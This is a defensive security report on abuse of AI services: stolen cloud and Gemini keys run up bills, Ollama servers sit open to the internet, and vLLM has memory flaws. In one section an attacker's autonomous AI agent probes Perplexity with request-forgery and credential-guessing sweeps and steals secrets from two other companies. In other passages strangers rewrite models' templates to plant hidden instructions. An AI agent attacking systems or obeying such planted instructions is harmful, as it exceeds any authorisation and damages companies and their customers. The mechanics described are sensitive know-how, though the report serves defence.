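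A cap also protects only the service it covers. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used the AI service that produced the bill. The attackers switched on Bedrock or the Gemini API with stolen credentials and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A company that buys its models from OpenAI may have a cap there but none on Bedrock, and nobody on its staff would be watching Bedrock usage. Cloud providers require customers to request access to some models, but Sysdig found that approval was sometimes automatic and otherwise usually came quickly after a short form. It called the requirement a "speed bump" and advised against treating it as a security measure.

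Attackers may also ask the cloud provider for a higher rate limit, according to *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques. Where the provider sets limits by region, attackers can use several regions at once, as in Sysdig's calculation.

The most useful defence is to set limits that the stolen identity can't change. AWS lets an organisation centrally set policies that limit what any identity in its accounts, including an administrator, can do. A company could block Bedrock in every account except the one that needs it, so a key stolen from any other account couldn't be used for LLMjacking on Bedrock. A policy that blocks only one named model is weaker, because the attacker can use another. The drawback of central control is that teams have to ask before trying a new model, which may be why companies leave these services available.

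Google also advises companies to restrict each key to particular models and uses, and to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident. Activation is a good warning sign because it should be rare and someone in the company should be able to explain it. AWS records requests for higher limits, which are a good warning sign for the same reasons.

Other records are easier to miss or lose. AWS classifies calls to a model as read-only, so an investigator who filters the event history to show only changes won't see them. Its standard log also omits prompts and answers, which customers have to record separately. In 2024 Sysdig saw attackers switch off this recording. The owner could still see which models the attackers had used, but not what they had asked. The proxy software in Sysdig's original case avoids AWS keys with this recording enabled, so turning it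 on may deter some resellers as well as help investigators.

### The failed attack on Perplexity

In autumn 2026, an attacker spent about two weeks trying to obtain Bedrock credentials from the AI search company Perplexity and got nothing. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes the attack based on Perplexity's own account.

The attacker started in late October with a few disposable accounts, which gave only an ordinary customer's access. On 2 November, after quiet exploration, an autonomous AI agent began sending requests in bulk. The largest sweep contained about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity reports a peak of more than 200 requests a second, which must have been brief because the sweep averaged about 62.

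Many of the requests were attempts at server-side request forgery, aimed at the cloud's credential lookup address. The agent tried redirects and domain names that point to a harmless address when the server checks them and to an internal one when it connects. Perplexity says its checks on outgoing addresses and users' permissions blocked every attempt.

The agent also tried to guess the names of secret files in the company's cloud storage. AWS's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups for more than 3,300 names over 14 hours, and the agent did not open any private files. Attempts to gain higher privileges or reach other customers' data also failed.

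Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent platform, detected the probing in application logs and alerted the security team on 2 November, the day the large sweeps began, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026). The quiet exploration in October apparently raised no alarm, so the probing agent's speed probably helped expose it. A more patient attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer but would still have needed a way past the checks.

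A rate limit on each account would have been a poor substitute for those checks, since the attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. With a limit of 60 requests a minute per account, 40 accounts could still have sent 31,200 requests in 13 minutes, about two-thirds of the largest sweep. A single working credential would have let the attacker run up charges on Bedrock, where limits on Perplexity's website would not apply.

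This is a company's description of its own successful defence, so some caution is reasonable. It is unusually detailed, though, partly because the attacker carelessly left more than 10,000 files open to anyone on a server that Perplexity found during the attack. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source security-testing framework that records what each agent learns and hands out new tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time. It later returned to 19 of the 37 approaches it had marked as dead ends and used them as starting points for new work, so a failed attempt doesn't mean that such an attacker has given up on that route.

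The files also showed that the agent had stolen secrets from two other companies, which Perplexity notified but did not name. At one of them, a developer had deleted a customer's login credential from the code, but Git, which tracks changes to code, had kept the earlier version. Nobody had revoked the credential, and the agent used it to take administrator control of the customer's workspace.

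## Google Cloud keys that gained access to Gemini

Many Google Cloud customers put their keys in public web pages on Google's advice, and some of those keys later began to work for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Anyone who copied one of these keys could run the models at the owner's expense and might also reach files the owner had stored with Gemini.

### How a public key became a secret

Google Cloud customers organise their work into projects, each with its own billing and list of enabled services. A standard Google API key, a string that begins with "AIza", identifies which project to bill for a request. A web page that shows a Google map must include one of these keys in its code, where any visitor can read it, because the visitor's browser contacts Google directly.

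Google told developers in its Maps instructions to paste the key into the page. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, said API keys were not secrets. This advice was reasonable at the time because someone who copied a Maps key could add to the owner's Maps bill but couldn't open private data with it, and Firebase protects its customers' data with separate access rules.

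In February 2026, Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described how the same keys became dangerous:

1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it in a web page. New keys were unrestricted by default, so the key is valid for every service enabled in the project.
2. Perhaps three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project to build an internal prototype.
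3. The Maps key now works for Gemini too. Google sends no warning, and neither the key nor its settings have changed.

The key only identifies the project. What its holder can reach depends on two lists of permissions:

services a key can use = services enabled in the project ∩ services the key allows

The symbol ∩ means that a service has to be on both lists. An unrestricted key allows every service, so it gains access to each new one that anyone enables in the project. An owner who checked the key in 2021 and never changed it could still be exposed in 2026.

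Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials. He considers the keys' access to Gemini a flaw in Google's design because the key was harmless when the developer published it. He also criticises Google for using the same format for public identifiers and secret credentials, which makes them impossible to tell apart by looking at the string. A company could have avoided the problem by enabling Gemini in a separate project, but only if it knew that its old Maps keys were at risk.

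### Truffle Security's search

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages and their code. It found 2,863 working Google keys that could also reach Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, international recruiting firms and Google itself.

One of Google's keys was in the public web page of a Google product. Copies in the Internet Archive showed that it had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on the page used AI. The researchers used the key to retrieve a list of available models from the Gemini API.

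Listing models shows that Gemini accepted the key, but not whether the project held any private files or how much a thief could have spent. The test therefore doesn't fully support Leon's claim that the key had "full access". The count of 2,863 is probably well below the true number of exposed keys, because Common Crawl holds only part of the web. The study doesn't report how many of these keys thieves had used.

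### What the keys exposed besides paid use

Two Gemini API endpoints can expose private data. One lists the files a project has uploaded, such as documents and datasets, and the other lists content the owner has cached for later prompts. Leon writes that a thief could reach anything the owner had stored through the API, starting with a single request containing the copied key.

It is less clear how much of a file a thief could read. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a note added on 30 August 2026 that users can't download files they have uploaded. They can download files that a model has generated, such as videos. The ban on downloads may not protect an uploaded document very well, because the model can read it and a thief could ask the model to summarise it or repeat parts of it. Google treated the flaw as more than a billing problem, classifying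 it in January as a privilege escalation that allowed reading.

A thief can also use up the project's quota, which stops the owner's Gemini features from working. None of this requires breaking into the owner's website or servers.

### An $82,000 bill in two days

A team of three developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. Someone obtained one of their keys and used it on 11 and 12 February 2026, mostly for Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models. The resulting bill was $82,314.44, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

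The thief's two-day bill was 457 times the team's usual monthly spending (news reports say 455, based on the rounded figure of $82,000). Comparing two days with a month understates how abnormal the traffic was. The team normally spent about $6 a day, and the thief spent about $41,000 a day, almost 6,900 times as much.

The next table shows the loss that would have remained with a spending cap at ten times normal use. It assumes that the thief spent a steady $1,715 an hour and that Google checked each request against an up-to-date spending total.

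| Cap | Most the team could owe for the two days | Time for the thief to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $82,314 (the actual bill) | – |
| $1,800 a month | $1,800 | 63 minutes |
| $60 a day | $120 | 2 minutes each day |

Even the monthly cap would have avoided 98% of the bill. At ten times normal spending, it is unlikely to be too tight for a small business.

It is not known how the thief got the key. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions the case alongside keys copied from public web pages, but gives no evidence that this key was public. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* attributes that idea to Reddit users. The case is good evidence of how quickly a Gemini bill can grow, but it doesn't show that an old Maps key was to blame.

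The owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil reported receiving a bill of about $14,000 in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Google's monitoring records attributed 593,546 of roughly 594,000 Gemini calls to one unrestricted key, which the shop had created in June 2021 for the map on its public website. The calls cost about 2.4 cents each on average. The records identify the key used for each call but not the person who used it.

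Another thread, *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, is about a Maps key from 2018. Truffle Security also heard from a small business in Canada with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who reported a $1 million bill. These are the victims' own accounts, and the $1 million claim comes from a message in a chat group, so it needs more support.

### Google's response and the present defaults

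Truffle Security reported the flaw on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for all 2,863 keys. By 12 December it had started to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

The general fix took longer. On 7 May 2026 Google blocked unrestricted keys that had been unused for an extended period, and on 19 June, 210 days after the first report, Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted standard key. The theft in Mexico happened between the first report and the June change. The table shows the effect of that change on a project with only Maps and Gemini enabled.

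| Services the key allows | What it reached before 19 June | What it reaches now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (unrestricted) | Maps and Gemini | Maps |
| Maps only | Maps | Maps |
| Maps and Gemini | Maps and Gemini | Maps and Gemini |
| Gemini only | Gemini | Gemini |

Enabling Gemini therefore no longer turns an old unrestricted Maps key into a Gemini key. A public key that explicitly allows both services still works for both. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from a small security vendor, describes how an AI coding tool can create such a key. The tool reuses the Firebase key already in an app's settings to run a new AI feature, and adds Gemini to the key's allowed services.

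Google's advice to customers could cause a similar mistake. In announcing the June change, Google told owners of unrestricted keys to restrict them to Gemini or create new ones. An owner who restricted a Maps key to Gemini would break the map and leave a working Gemini key in a public page. Google's fuller instructions avoid this problem by having owners of shared keys allow the other services, exclude Gemini, and create a separate key for it. One customer who received Google's warning wrote in *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026* that they had looked through every project in their organisation without finding the affected key.

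New keys have safer defaults. Since 28 May, Google AI Studio, the website where most developers get a Gemini key, has issued "authorization keys". According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, these work only for Gemini by default, and each belongs to a service account whose permissions the owner can set in detail. Google also says it quickly blocks keys it detects as leaked, but a thief can still use one at the owner's expense until then. Truffle Security reports that anyone creating a key in the main Google Cloud console must now choose at least one service restriction.

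Google had planned to reject all standard keys from September 2026, including restricted ones. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google removed that notice from its documentation on 26 September, and Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. Old restricted keys therefore appear to remain usable for now, so their owners still need to check what each one allows.

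### The dispute over who should pay

The team in Mexico asked Google to reduce the bill, but Google had not offered an adjustment, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Tom's Hardware guessed that Google was relying on contract terms that require customers to protect their keys. One of the developers complained that Google lacks "basic guardrails for catastrophic usage anomalies".

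PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* argues that developers made no mistake and that Google changed the rules without telling them. That is persuasive for old Maps keys, whose owners had followed Google's instructions. A contractual duty to keep a key secret makes little sense if the supplier has told the customer to publish it. Google can fairly answer that owners could always restrict their keys and that its console warned about unrestricted ones, but a warning about unauthorised use of a Maps key would have led few people to expect an AI bill.

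In the Mexican case, this argument depends on how the thief got the key, but the complaint about guardrails does not. A provider that can see an account spending thousands of times its normal amount is better placed to stop it than three developers who may be asleep, and Google would have lost little by pausing the account to check with them.

### Which restrictions work on a public key

Google lets owners restrict which services a key can call and where requests can come from. The source restriction is usually a list of allowed IP addresses or websites.

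| Restriction | What Google checks | Can someone with a copy get round it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | Which service the request is for | No, but they can use the services it allows |
| Network address | The address that sent the request | Only by sending requests from an allowed address |
| Referring website | The web page named in the request | Yes, by naming an allowed page |

A service restriction is the most useful of these for a key in a web page. Google applies it to every request, and a thief can't change it without access to the owner's account. A thief with a Maps-only key can use only Maps, even if the owner later enables other services. The owner may still have to pay for some of the thief's Maps requests, so a low Maps quota is also worth setting.

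Restricting a key to certain network addresses is also a strong protection, even against someone who has the key. The thief would have to take over a permitted machine or get it to send requests for them. This restriction suits a key that a company uses from its own servers, which have known addresses, but it can't protect a key in a public web page, because those requests come from visitors' browsers all over the world.

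A website restriction relies on the referrer, a line in the request that identifies the page that made it. Ordinary browsers fill this in accurately, so the restriction stops another website from using the key for its own map. But Leon and Abbi Labs both warn that a thief's program can put any address there. A thief who copied the key from a web page already knows which site's address to use.

A web page therefore can't safely hold a key that works for Gemini. Google tells developers to put the key on their own server, which receives the visitor's request and calls Gemini. The server can check that the visitor has signed in and limit each visitor's usage. Without these controls, strangers could still run up the bill through the server, as they can with a public chatbot.

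Once a Gemini key has leaked, only disabling it reliably stops the thief. In its checklist, Google tells owners to create a new key, update their software and confirm that it works before disabling the old one, so that their product stays online. If the update took four hours, a thief using the key at the rate of the Mexican theft would run up nearly $6,900 in charges, more than three years of that team's normal spending. A small business should therefore disable the leaked key first and accept the interruption.

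## Ollama servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free, open-source program that downloads AI models and runs them on the user's own computer. Other programs reach those models through Ollama's API, which requires no key or password. This works well as long as only programs on the same computer can connect. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 Ollama servers open to anyone on the internet, and that 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had used them.

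### How a local server becomes public

By default, Ollama listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, an address reachable only from the same computer. To use the models from another machine, a user can set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network the computer belongs to. A home router will often still block outside connections, but on a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, this setting opens the API to the whole internet.

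Docker, a program for running containers, can have the same effect. Elestio's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Wide Open Right Now* warns that the usual way of publishing a container's port makes it available on all networks, so an owner may expose a server without ever changing Ollama's own setting.

An Ollama server can be reachable from the internet even if it listens only locally. Ollama's documentation includes sample settings for Nginx, a common reverse proxy, and for two tunnelling services that give a local program a public web address. None of the samples includes a login, so unless the owner adds one, the proxy or tunnel passes anyone's requests to the local server.

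### What any caller can do

The API manages models as well as running them, and it doesn't ask for credentials for either.

| Action | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| List the models | Shows what is installed and what is running |
| Read a model's details | Shows its settings, prompt template and sometimes its system prompt |
| Run a model | Uses the owner's processor and electricity |
| Download a model to the server | Can fill the disk |
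| Delete a model | Breaks any program that relies on it |
| Create or alter a model | Can add instructions that change its answers |
| Upload a model elsewhere | Copies the weights, including those of private models |

In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack), a researcher confirmed on their own server that Ollama deletes a model without requiring a credential. They argue that earlier coverage paid too much attention to people using models for free and too little to unauthorized changes like this. That seems right. If a stranger alters the model behind a shop's chatbot, the shop's software keeps calling it by the same name, and customers receive answers shaped by the stranger's instructions.

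Unauthorized use often costs the owner little. A home computer that draws an extra 400 watts all month uses 288 kilowatt-hours, or about $58 of electricity at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Delays may be a bigger problem for the owner. By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more. If each request takes ten seconds, an owner whose request is last in a full queue waits about 85 minutes.

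An open server can cost its owner more if it passes requests to a paid service. Once the owner signs in to Ollama's cloud service, the local API authenticates cloud requests for anyone who calls it. Benjamin Marr of the security company Intruder reports in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* that he found 518 models on open servers that were really connections to well-known commercial models. A stranger who finds such a server can use the owner's paid access without seeing a key.

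### Tool calling on an open server

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reported in *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) that more than 48% of the Ollama hosts it observed advertised tool calling, though a host can do so without having any tools connected. SentinelLABS considered tools combined with missing authentication the most severe risk it had found.

Ollama's *Tool calling* documentation shows the exchange with a weather example:

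1. The caller's program sends a question and a description of a tool that looks up temperatures.
2. The model replies that it wants to use the tool for New York.
3. The caller's program looks up the temperature and sends the result back.
4. The model uses the result in its answer.

The caller provides the tool and runs it. Spring's *Tool Calling*, the documentation for an application framework, also states that the model never gets direct access to the services behind the tools. A stranger who uses a plain Ollama server this way is therefore running tools on their own machine, and the model can't open the owner's files. The 48% is the share of hosts with a model that can take part in such an exchange.

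Tools can also endanger the owner in two other situations. The first is when an open application in front of the model runs tools for its visitors. Marr found 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and at least one offered tools for writing files and running code. The second is when a stranger has altered the model that the owner's own agent relies on. The model can then output harmful tool calls, which the agent may carry out with the owner's permissions. SentinelLABS's data don't show how many hosts were in either situation.

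### Why the counts differ

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries. The host count is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once.

A running total of servers can far exceed the number online at any one time. If 1,000 servers are always on and 100 new ones appear each day and vanish the next, a scan on any day finds 1,100, but after 293 days the total has reached 30,300. Home internet connections can also change address, so one computer may count as several hosts.

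The study recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each reachable host about once a day, roughly that many hosts were typically online. The figures for the persistent core are consistent with this assumption. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. They averaged roughly 240 observations each, which would mean they were reachable on about four days in five.

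Other researchers counted different things. LeakIX, a service that scans for exposed systems, published its count in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company Cyera, gives the highest estimate.

| Source | Number | What it counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days |
| insecurestack, April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Results of one search on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices |
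| LeakIX, February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers its own scans found without authentication |
| Rapid7, November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in a scan on one day |
| Marr | 1,652 of over 5,200 | Servers in a sample that answered "Hello" |
| Cyera, May 2026 | About 300,000 | Not stated |

The Shodan count is close to SentinelLABS's daily estimate, so about 25,000 is a reasonable figure for servers visible at one time in late 2025 and early 2026. Cyera doesn't explain how it counted its 300,000. That figure could be another running total, so it is too uncertain to use as the number of servers open on a given day.

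Marr's sample is much smaller because he started from public certificate records and looked for names such as "ai" and "llm" at the start of a web address. He then sent "Hello" to servers that listed a model, and 31% answered. An answer proves that a stranger can use the model, but a server that didn't answer might require a login, be overloaded or have failed to load the model. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) likewise warns that an open port alone doesn't confirm an exposed model.

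These counts don't support the idea of explosive growth. The insecurestack article compares the 25,000 with the 1,139 servers that Cisco found on Shodan in September 2025 and argues that improved indexing can't explain the whole 22-fold increase. But SentinelLABS recorded an average of nearly 25,000 observations a day over much of 2025, so most of the servers probably existed already and Cisco's search missed them. Rapid7's lower count in November doesn't establish a decline either, because its scan used a different method.

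### Scanning, testing and selling access

Much of the evidence about attackers comes from honeypots, which are decoys that imitate an open Ollama server and record every request. A honeypot has no real users, so researchers can assume that anyone who contacts it is looking for servers.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* attributes 80,469 of them to two network addresses. Over eleven days, the operator used these addresses to request more than 73 models, mostly with trivial prompts such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. The operator wanted to know which model would answer, probably to find misconfigured gateways to commercial models. GreyNoise thinks researchers or bug hunters were probably behind a separate campaign that tried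 to make servers contact outside addresses.

An ordinary rate limit would not have stopped this. If each session was one request, the two addresses together sent about five requests a minute, far below a limit of 60.

Pillar Security, an AI security company, recorded 35,000 sessions on its own decoys in December and January, about 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, traced part of this traffic to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%. They describe a supply chain with three stages:

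1. A network of bots looks for open AI servers.
2. Machines connected to silver.inc test the servers, usually two to eight hours later, to see which models they offer and how good the answers are.
3. The marketplace sells access and accepts payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency.

If an owner opens a server for testing and leaves it open overnight, it could be on a reseller's list by morning.

Not every one of the 35,000 sessions was a theft, and not all of them came from silver.inc. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for Model Context Protocol servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. The GreyNoise and Pillar totals may also overlap, because one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, responsible for 30,514 sessions, is in the address range that Pillar links to silver.inc. The sum of the two totals is therefore a poor measure of the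 number of attackers.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), from the fraud detection company Vectoral, describes 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as asking for a list of models. Only about 6% of the addresses, or fewer than 700, asked a model to generate anything, and some of those requests may also have been tests.

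Decoy servers are good evidence of how quickly strangers arrive, what they ask for and which tools they use. They can't show how many real servers were abused or how much their owners lost. They may also miss careful attackers who recognise a decoy and leave.

Rapid7's scan is more useful for that question because it examined real servers. It found models with names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, apparently left as markers, on 3,091 servers, and some of the names included the server's own address. On 1,817 servers it found models loaded from a bare network address instead of a named library. Only 4,209 servers had any trace, so at least 699 had both. The markers are strong evidence that strangers changed these servers, but not that they stole data or used much processing time. Some owners may have loaded models from a bare address themselves. The scan would miss the simplest kind of abuse, running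 a model already on the server, because that leaves nothing in the model list.

### Open servers as engines for attack tools

Some callers want a model to control hacking software. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched someone connect an automated security-testing tool to an open Ollama server. The tool prompted the model to identify software, match it to known flaws and decide what to try next. It ran for about eight and a half hours, and the operator came back two days later with a more developed version.

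The tool sent its complete instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read them. All the targets, including practice applications the operator had apparently built, were on private networks, and Sysdig says the tool's purpose remains unclear. The case therefore shows unauthorised use of a model to develop an attack tool, but not an attack on a real victim.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators tried to run agents through Zenity's decoys between March and May 2026, two of them with security-testing frameworks. One operator told the agent to test a real French auction website, but Zenity blocked the attempt before it could finish. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an attackers' agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

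This kind of use harms outsiders more than the server's owner, who may notice only high processor usage. There is no account to suspend, and SentinelLABS adds that the owner may be impossible to reach, since it could not classify the network type of 19% of the hosts.

### The memory leak of 2026

An open API also exposes flaws in the software behind it. In May 2026 Cyera published details of CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that let a caller copy parts of an Ollama server's memory with three requests. Its severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

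The flaw was in how Ollama handled uploaded model files. Each file includes a value for how much data it contains, and vulnerable versions didn't check that value against the actual size. A caller could set it much too high, and Ollama would read past the end of the file into whatever was next in memory. Ollama then saved this material as part of a new model, which the caller could send to their own server with the normal upload function.

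According to Cyera, the material could include:

- other people's prompts and conversations;
- system prompts from the models in use;
- environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include API keys;
- code and tool results, if the owner had connected a coding agent.

Each attempt to read a server's memory returned only data near the uploaded file, but an attacker could try again. A hobbyist's machine that runs one model may hold little of interest, while a company's shared assistant could reveal the work of many employees. A leaked API key can extend the damage to services unrelated to Ollama.

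Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither of the two functions for creating and uploading models required authentication. Anyone who could reach the port could therefore exploit the flaw, whereas a login would have limited it to people with an account. A rate limit would have made almost no difference, because the attack needs only three requests.

Ollama listens only locally by default, but many owners use the documented setting that opens it to all networks, according to the CVE record reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). The record corrects Cyera's advisory, which says that Ollama listens on all networks by default. Not every installation with the flaw was therefore exposed to the internet, and updated servers were safe from the flaw even if they were open.

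Owners had to know that they needed to update. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February, according to GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) says the fix came out that day in version 0.17.1. The CVE record didn't appear until May, and Cyera had warned Ollama that users wouldn't realise the update was urgent unless the company labelled it as a security fix. For more than two months, an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old and new code, while most owners had never heard of it.

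### The argument over a built-in login

Users have asked Ollama to add authentication since October 2023. LeakIX lists several requests that the developers closed and a working implementation that they rejected in September 2024. Ollama's founder said that organisations use many kinds of login, so the developers prefer to provide a simple API that people can put behind a proxy they choose.

LeakIX calls this negligence. It argues that ordinary users will follow a quick guide, open the port and never set up a proxy, and that anyone will be able to exploit each new flaw. It found about 1,000 servers still running versions with a serious 2024 flaw that allows remote code execution. LeakIX also points to Redis, a database program that once had similar defaults and in 2016 began refusing outside connections unless the owner had explicitly allowed them.

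The developers' argument is fair for large organisations, which usually have their own login systems, but less convincing for someone with one rented server. A simple optional key wouldn't prevent a company from using its own proxy. Ollama could also require owners to set a key, or confirm that they don't want one, before it listens on a public network. Some owners could still choose to expose a server without a key, but fewer would do so by accident.

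### Three ways to close the server

Owners can make Ollama listen only locally, so that only programs on the same machine can reach the API. They can also put a proxy in front of it that limits access to users with a login, or place it on a private network, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which approved devices can join over the internet.

| Remedy | Who can still reach the API | What remains exposed to them |
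| --- | --- | --- |
| Listening only locally | Programs on the same computer | The whole API |
| Proxy with a login | Anyone with a valid credential | Whatever functions the proxy forwards |
| Private network | Every device on that network | The whole API |

Configuring the server to accept only local connections is the best choice for someone who uses the models on one computer. It hides the server from internet scans, and the user loses nothing by it. Malware on that computer can still use the API, and the owner must make sure that no proxy or tunnel forwards outside requests to the server.

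A proxy suits a server that people need to reach from many places. A chatbot has to run a model but not create, delete or upload one, so the proxy can forward only chat requests. That would have blocked the memory leak even for an attacker with a valid login. If port 11434 is still directly reachable from the internet, though, attackers can bypass the proxy and its login.

A private network is convenient for a small team because their programs need no changes, but it gives every connected device access. A flaw in NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw shows the risk. On Windows, it made Ollama listen beyond the local address without requiring a login. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a hostile web page could then reach the server through the user's browser.

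DNS rebinding starts with a web address that leads to the attacker's site. Once the page has loaded, the attacker changes the address to point to the Ollama server, and the browser treats the two as the same site. Ollama normally checks which site a browser request came from, but *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that these checks fail when Ollama listens beyond the local address. The page could then rewrite a model's template to add hidden instructions that would affect every later conversation. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't help, because the requests come from a browser already inside the network.

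For a team with sensitive data, it makes sense to combine a private network with a proxy that requires a login and forwards only requests for the functions people need. Outsiders then can't reach the proxy, and an attacker who compromises a laptop on the network can't alter the models without bypassing it.

Any changes made to models while a server was open to the internet remain after the port is closed, so it is safer for the owner to remove unfamiliar models and download the others again. Cyera also advises replacing any API keys and other secrets that were in the server's memory, since someone may already have copied them.

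## Taking over the server: flaws in vLLM and similar software

Before version 0.14.1, a caller could take over some vLLM servers by sending them a link to a malicious video. This is remote code execution, which means making a server run the attacker's program by sending it data over the network. The attacker can then use anything the serving process can, including other customers' prompts and the model itself, without a key or an account.

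### How an error message revealed a memory address

The flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined two mistakes. The first weakened address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a defence in which the operating system puts a program's data at random places in memory each time the program starts. With ASLR, an attacker who can overwrite memory usually has to guess where the data is, and a wrong guess tends to crash the program.

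According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM leaked a memory address when a caller sent a broken image. The image library's error message included the address, and vLLM returned the whole message to the caller. The leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed to work out the memory layout from about 4 billion to about 8.

The message revealed about 29 of the address's 32 random bits, which cut the number of possible guesses from roughly 4 billion (2³²) to eight (2³). If the address had stayed secret, a limit of 60 requests a minute would have been a strong defence, because 4 billion guesses would take well over a century. Eight guesses would take eight seconds, plus the time the server needs to restart after each crash.

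The second mistake was in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, which vLLM used to read video. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the decoder used values in the file to decide which block of memory each part of the picture went into, without checking that it would fit. Data that doesn't fit spills into neighbouring memory (a heap overflow). An attacker with a good idea of the memory layout can use the spill to change what the program does next.

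The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity but affected only servers running a model that accepts video, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). The "millions" in OX Security's title is therefore doubtful. The article cites over 3 million downloads a month, but one server can account for many downloads, and many servers have no video model. Orca Security found no confirmed attacks using the flaw, which was not in the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

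Companies that get vLLM as part of a commercial product also depend on the supplier for updates. NVD's change history shows Red Hat adding fixes for one of its AI products on 29 June 2026, almost five months after the flaw became public.

### The address leak returned

vLLM's developers replaced the faulty decoder and added a filter that removed memory addresses from error messages. They introduced the filter on 9 January. Six days later they added a new group of API addresses, compatible with Anthropic's format, and didn't apply the filter to it. They made the same omission in March and again in May.

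OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) records that security researcher Kai Aizen found five places where the leak remained. Versions up to 0.23.0 had the problem. Its severity score was only 5.3, which is reasonable because a memory address alone doesn't let anyone run code, but it would make the next memory flaw much easier to exploit. Aizen suggested filtering every outgoing error in one place, so that developers wouldn't have to remember the filter each time they added a feature.

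### Submitted embeddings

An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-62164, also let callers corrupt the server's memory. Some programs send embeddings, which are ready-made lists of numbers, to a model instead of text. If most of the numbers are zero, the program can send only the nonzero numbers and their positions to save space.

For example, a list of 1,000 numbers might contain a 7 at position 400 and zeros everywhere else. The server reserves room for 1,000 numbers and writes the 7 at the position the caller gives. If the caller gives position 5,000, the server writes the 7 outside the reserved space, overwriting something else. PyTorch, the library that does this work, stopped checking positions by default in version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't turn the check back on.

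NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* describes the result as a crash and "potentially" remote code execution, so the evidence for a full takeover is weaker than for the video flaw. Any user with API access could exploit the flaw, according to Wiz researchers quoted in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025). Neither source reports an attack.

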